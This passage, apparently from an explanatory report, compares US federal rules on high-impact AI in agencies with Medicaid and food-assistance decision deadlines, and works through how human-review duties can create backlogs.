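The equivalent US rules are already in force. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Systems that decide eligibility for benefits or detect fraud in government services are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them, provide suitable human oversight and train their operators. People affected by a decision must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal when appropriate.

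The memorandum requires agencies to assess an AI system's expected benefits against their existing process, using measures such as cost and customer experience. An agency could include waiting times in that comparison. The memorandum does not define "timely" as a number of days or specify how many reviewers an agency needs.

Many of the systems described earlier would fall outside these rules. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably leaves out a program like Michigan's even if a federal agency ran it. Yet a fixed rule can create a backlog just as quickly as a learned one. Agencies can also grant waivers, and small, temporary pilots are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

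Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied and provided the required information for 90 high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. Several large departments, including Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, had published no update. FedScoop describes tests, assessments and appeal processes, but not whether agencies had enough reviewers. An agency with too few could meet the deadline and still have a long queue.

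### Deadlines for benefit decisions

US federal regulations limit how long states can take to decide applications for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States have 90 days for applications based on disability and 45 days for all others (eCFR). The limits do not apply in unusual circumstances, such as when a doctor delays a required step or there is an emergency beyond the agency's control. Another rule, reproduced in Casemine's *Furnishing Medicaid* (2016), requires states to provide Medicaid without delays caused by their own procedures, and to continue it until they find a person ineligible.

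For food assistance, the State of Connecticut's *7 CFR § 273.2(g)* guidance requires a decision within 30 days. Montana DPHHS's *Expedited Services* gives a limit of seven calendar days for eligible households in immediate need.

| Rule | Limits waiting time? | Requires human review? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Requires oversight of the system, but not a check of every case |
| Federal memorandum on AI | Only "timely", with no number of days | Requires oversight, and access to human review for affected people when appropriate |
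| Medicaid deadlines | 45 days, or 90 for disability | The deadlines do not require it |
| Food assistance deadlines | 30 days, or seven in urgent cases | The deadlines do not require it |

A deadline protects applicants only if the agency can meet it, and it can also create bad incentives. If an agency reports only the share of cases it finishes on time, finishing a late case after 50 days looks no better than finishing it after 400. Staff might also refuse an incomplete application just before the deadline, which closes the case on time but may bring it back as an appeal. An agency can detect the first problem by tracking the age of its oldest cases and the second by tracking the share of cases that return. The federal rule for continuing unemployment claims described earlier offers more protection than a deadline alone, because it requires the state to resume payment if it has not decided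 in time.

A duty to review can itself create a queue if nobody adds staff. For example, an agency's software might propose 2,000 refusals a week. Three reviewers working 35 hours each, at 15 minutes a review, can check 420 cases a week. If a fifth of the refused applicants ask for a review, the reviewers receive 400 cases and can just keep up. If a person must check every refusal before it takes effect, the agency needs at least 15 reviewers. With three, the backlog grows by 1,580 cases a week.

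The three reviewers can check about 2,700 cases within the 45-day limit, so any case that joins a longer queue will be late. The queue reaches this length in less than two weeks. The on-time figures would not show a late case until the ninth week, but a manager who divided the number of cases in the queue by the number finished each week would see the problem in the second week.
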